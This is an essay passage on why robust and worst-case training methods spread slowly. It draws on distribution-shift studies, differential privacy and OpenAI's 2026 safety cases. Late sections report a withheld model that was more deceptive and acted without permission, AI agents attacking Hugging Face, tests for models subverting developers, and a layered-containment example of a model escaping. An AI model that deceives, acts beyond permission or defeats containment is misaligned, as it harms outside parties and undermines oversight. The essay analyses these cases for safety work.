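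The drawbacks of robust methods may matter more when competitors don't face them. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A point lost on a well-known benchmark is visible on the day of release, while better results for a small group may go unnoticed. This argument can explain why even methods with small drawbacks had few users, but it depends as much on how people compare models as on the drawbacks themselves.

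### Broader data instead of a special objective

Developers had less reason to change the objective if ordinary training on better data already made models more robust. Taori and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on photographs collected in new ways and found that most robustness techniques did not reduce the loss of accuracy on these photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which often helped but left most of the loss in place.

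Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that a model's accuracy on its usual test set often predicts its accuracy on shifted data very well. The relation is close to linear after a transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on shifted data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on usual data}) + b,$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.5. A model with 90% accuracy on the usual test then has about 78% on the shifted one, and improving the first figure to 95% raises the second to about 87%. A developer who works only on average accuracy gets the other gain free. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including one dataset of tissue images from different hospitals.

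A model above the line is more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, was the most striking early example. The table compares CLIP, which was not trained specifically on ImageNet's labelled examples, with a ResNet-101 that was.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
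| ObjectNet (unusual angles and settings) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |

CLIP differed from the older model in many ways, so Fang and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the amount of data, the variety of data, captions in training, text prompts at test time and the loss function. To separate the effect of captions from that of variety, they recovered the original captions of more than 460,000 ImageNet photographs and trained CLIP-style models on them. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training data accounted for most of the gain in robustness, and that the other four contributed little or nothing. Because the amount of data was one of those four, this is weaker support for scale than people sometimes assume.

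Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported in 2025 that CLIP did much worse on sketches and other renditions when it was retrained on web data restricted to natural photographs. The original CLIP had seen such images in training, so these tests were hardly a new distribution for it. This result supports the advice to collect varied data, but it does not show how well a model will do on something absent from the web.

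Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for subsets where models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found coherent ones, sometimes making up more than half of the set, that the overall average had hidden. Because they selected the subsets for this pattern, the size of the reversal means little in itself. But the result undermines the assumption that when average accuracy rises, accuracy improves on every kind of case.

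In 2026 OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more prone to act without permission. The newer model was therefore less reliable in an important respect. However, OpenAI responded to the summer's incidents partly by training models on more situations where they could harm external systems, and by improving its reward models. This fits the view that developers prefer to fix failures with broader training, though it doesn't show that the fix works.

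Broader training data is probably the best explanation for the continued use of ERM under natural distribution shift. This explanation also agrees with the reweighting theorem, since the choice of examples matters in overparameterized networks but weighting them differently has little effect. It explains much less about attacks, because a backdoor needed the same 250 poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text.

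### Fast comparison on shared scores

Machine learning researchers reward results that others can check quickly. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, David Donoho (2024) calls this way of working "frictionless reproducibility", which combines shared data, code that anyone can rerun, and open competition on an agreed score. A researcher can download last month's best method, change one part and see by the next day whether the score rises. Donoho credits this practice with much of the speed of recent progress.

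In *Benchmarking Culture*, Recht (2026) explains how this leads to averages. People who want an evaluation to be fair and understandable reduce it to a number. To cover many contexts, they test in many instances and report the average. Once everyone has agreed on the number, the field optimizes it, and Recht thinks machine learning then becomes "practically optimal by definition". He too sees advantages in this culture, applauding the field's honesty about competition and crediting the ImageNet contest with the adoption of neural networks. In his view, classical statistics has mostly given machine learning bad advice, and open code, data and models would help the field more than additional significance tests. His view is supported by the finding that reusing test sets has had a surprisingly small effect.

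A worst-case score fits less easily into a benchmark competition, because it depends on how hard someone has searched for failures. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences against adversarial images that had appeared at a single conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradients that an attacker would follow, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The original tests had used attacks too weak to find these failures. An average score on a fixed test set can also mislead, but it doesn't fall when someone devises a better attack.

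Yet many worst-case scores are as quick to compute as an average. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, for example, is easy to calculate once the images have group labels, and dozens of papers have tried to improve it. On DomainBed, carefully tuned ERM matched the specialized methods. Researchers in these areas tested the new objectives fairly, and some did not outperform ERM.

The explanation may also be becoming outdated. Recht argues that people now judge coding agents by programmers' experiences and managers' hopes, and that no leaderboard will settle the matter. That would make average scores less influential, but customers' general impressions are not a worst-case criterion either.

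### Slow adoption in applied statistics

Robust methods also spread slowly in applied statistics, as Stigler described in his 2010 history, and deep learning can't be the reason. Least squares was still the usual way to fit a line decades after Huber's paper.

The five explanations fit this case badly. Huber's guarantee was exact, he wrote down the set of distributions in one line, and his estimator loses little precision on clean data. More data doesn't remove the bias that one-sided errors cause. Shared benchmarks and downloadable code became common later.

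Other reasons seem more likely. Analysts already removed obvious outliers by hand, which gave them much of the benefit. On Stigler's historical data, the mean did about as well as most of the other estimators tested. After the Princeton study, a practitioner who wanted to replace the mean had no obvious choice among dozens of estimators. Similarly, machine learning developers already filter documents before training, and anyone who wants a robust objective must choose among many that rank differently from one study to the next.

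### Differential privacy as a counterexample

Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee that organizations did adopt. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006. In its common form, a randomized algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

for every set of outputs *S* and every pair of datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record. Here ε limits the loss of privacy and has nothing to do with contamination. The inequality must hold for the most unusual record in the most unusual dataset, whatever an attacker already knows.

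To train a network with differential privacy, developers clip the gradient of each example separately, average the results and add random noise. Clipping limits how much any example can change the update, and the noise hides the remaining influence. The privacy proof doesn't need a convex loss, so it covers deep networks. Clipping each example's gradient is closer to Huber's method than the usual clipping of the batch gradient.

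Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, was trained in this way from the start. Its guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ of about one in ten billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, an attacker who thought there was a 1% chance that a given sequence was in the training data could raise that estimate to at most about 7% by studying the model, apart from the allowance δ. If ten sequences contain the same secret, the factor rises to e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the guarantee no longer gives that secret any meaningful protection. Google's researchers estimated that privately trained models are about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

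The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, with ε = 17.14 for the redistricting data on persons. This allows one person's data to change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to about 28 million. Neither a loose guarantee nor a large loss of performance prevented adoption, which is evidence that neither alone explains DRO's limited influence.

Two differences seem important. A statistician can define neighbouring datasets without predicting anything about the future, so the missing ambiguity set isn't a problem. The Bureau also had a legal duty to keep answers confidential, and its own researchers had shown that they could reconstruct individual records from tables published after the previous census. Low average risk across the population would not have satisfied someone whose record had leaked. Outside parties have rarely been able to insist on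 worst-case training in the same way. However, VaultGemma is far smaller than a frontier model, so it doesn't show that differential privacy has reached frontier training.

### Safety cases after the Hugging Face attack

Such a demand may have started to form in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with safety cases as the ideal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. This definition allows some risk, as does the one in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which uses the phrase "acceptably safe".

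OpenAI's guidelines divide the technical work into alignment training, containment and monitoring. Bu (卜) describes the guidelines in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"). Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto a run, and training stops automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude deployment. By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of its new processes.

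Critics disagreed about how strong the assurance should be, which is the old dispute between average and worst-case criteria applied to a training run. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who thought OpenAI's position was that training must go ahead and the company would try to minimize incidents. Heelan wanted a guarantee that training would not interfere with outsiders' systems, and thought that if this was difficult to give, that was the lab's problem. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could and did pay for it, but not if the possible damage was unlimited.

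OpenAI has also asked governments for rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company wants shared definitions of "high-quality evidence". So there is now demand for stronger evidence, and some critics want guarantees, but calls for mathematical guarantees are harder to find.

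Like the worst-case traditions, the proposals assume an adversary, but they seem to have taken the idea from computer security and safety engineering. thezvi's outline of the guidelines includes "worst-case stress tests", and Bu describes continuous attempts to break the containment. Neither account mentions an ambiguity set, a contamination model or a regret bound. thezvi also worries that the guidelines rely on enumerating risks, which is the same problem that ambiguity sets have. In November OpenAI proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry and, according to Anews, suggested perplexity, a transformed average loss, as one of the common measures.

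Outside assessors are to check some of the claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four that the evaluation organization Apollo Research will examine, including that strong red-teaming does not lead models to subvert their developers' intentions. Failing to find subversion is evidence about the attacks that someone tried, and its value depends on the assessors' access. One safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages.

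DRO could contribute to such arguments even if nobody trains a model with it. OpenAI organizes its protections in four layers, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. Suppose each layer fails in 1% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all four layers fail together in one of every 100 million such situations. Let the ambiguity set contain every joint distribution with those four failure rates. In the worst distribution, the layers always fail together, and the combined failure rate is 1%, a million times higher. Testing each layer separately cannot distinguish independent failures from simultaneous ones. A tester would have to attack all four layers at once, as a capable model trying to escape would.
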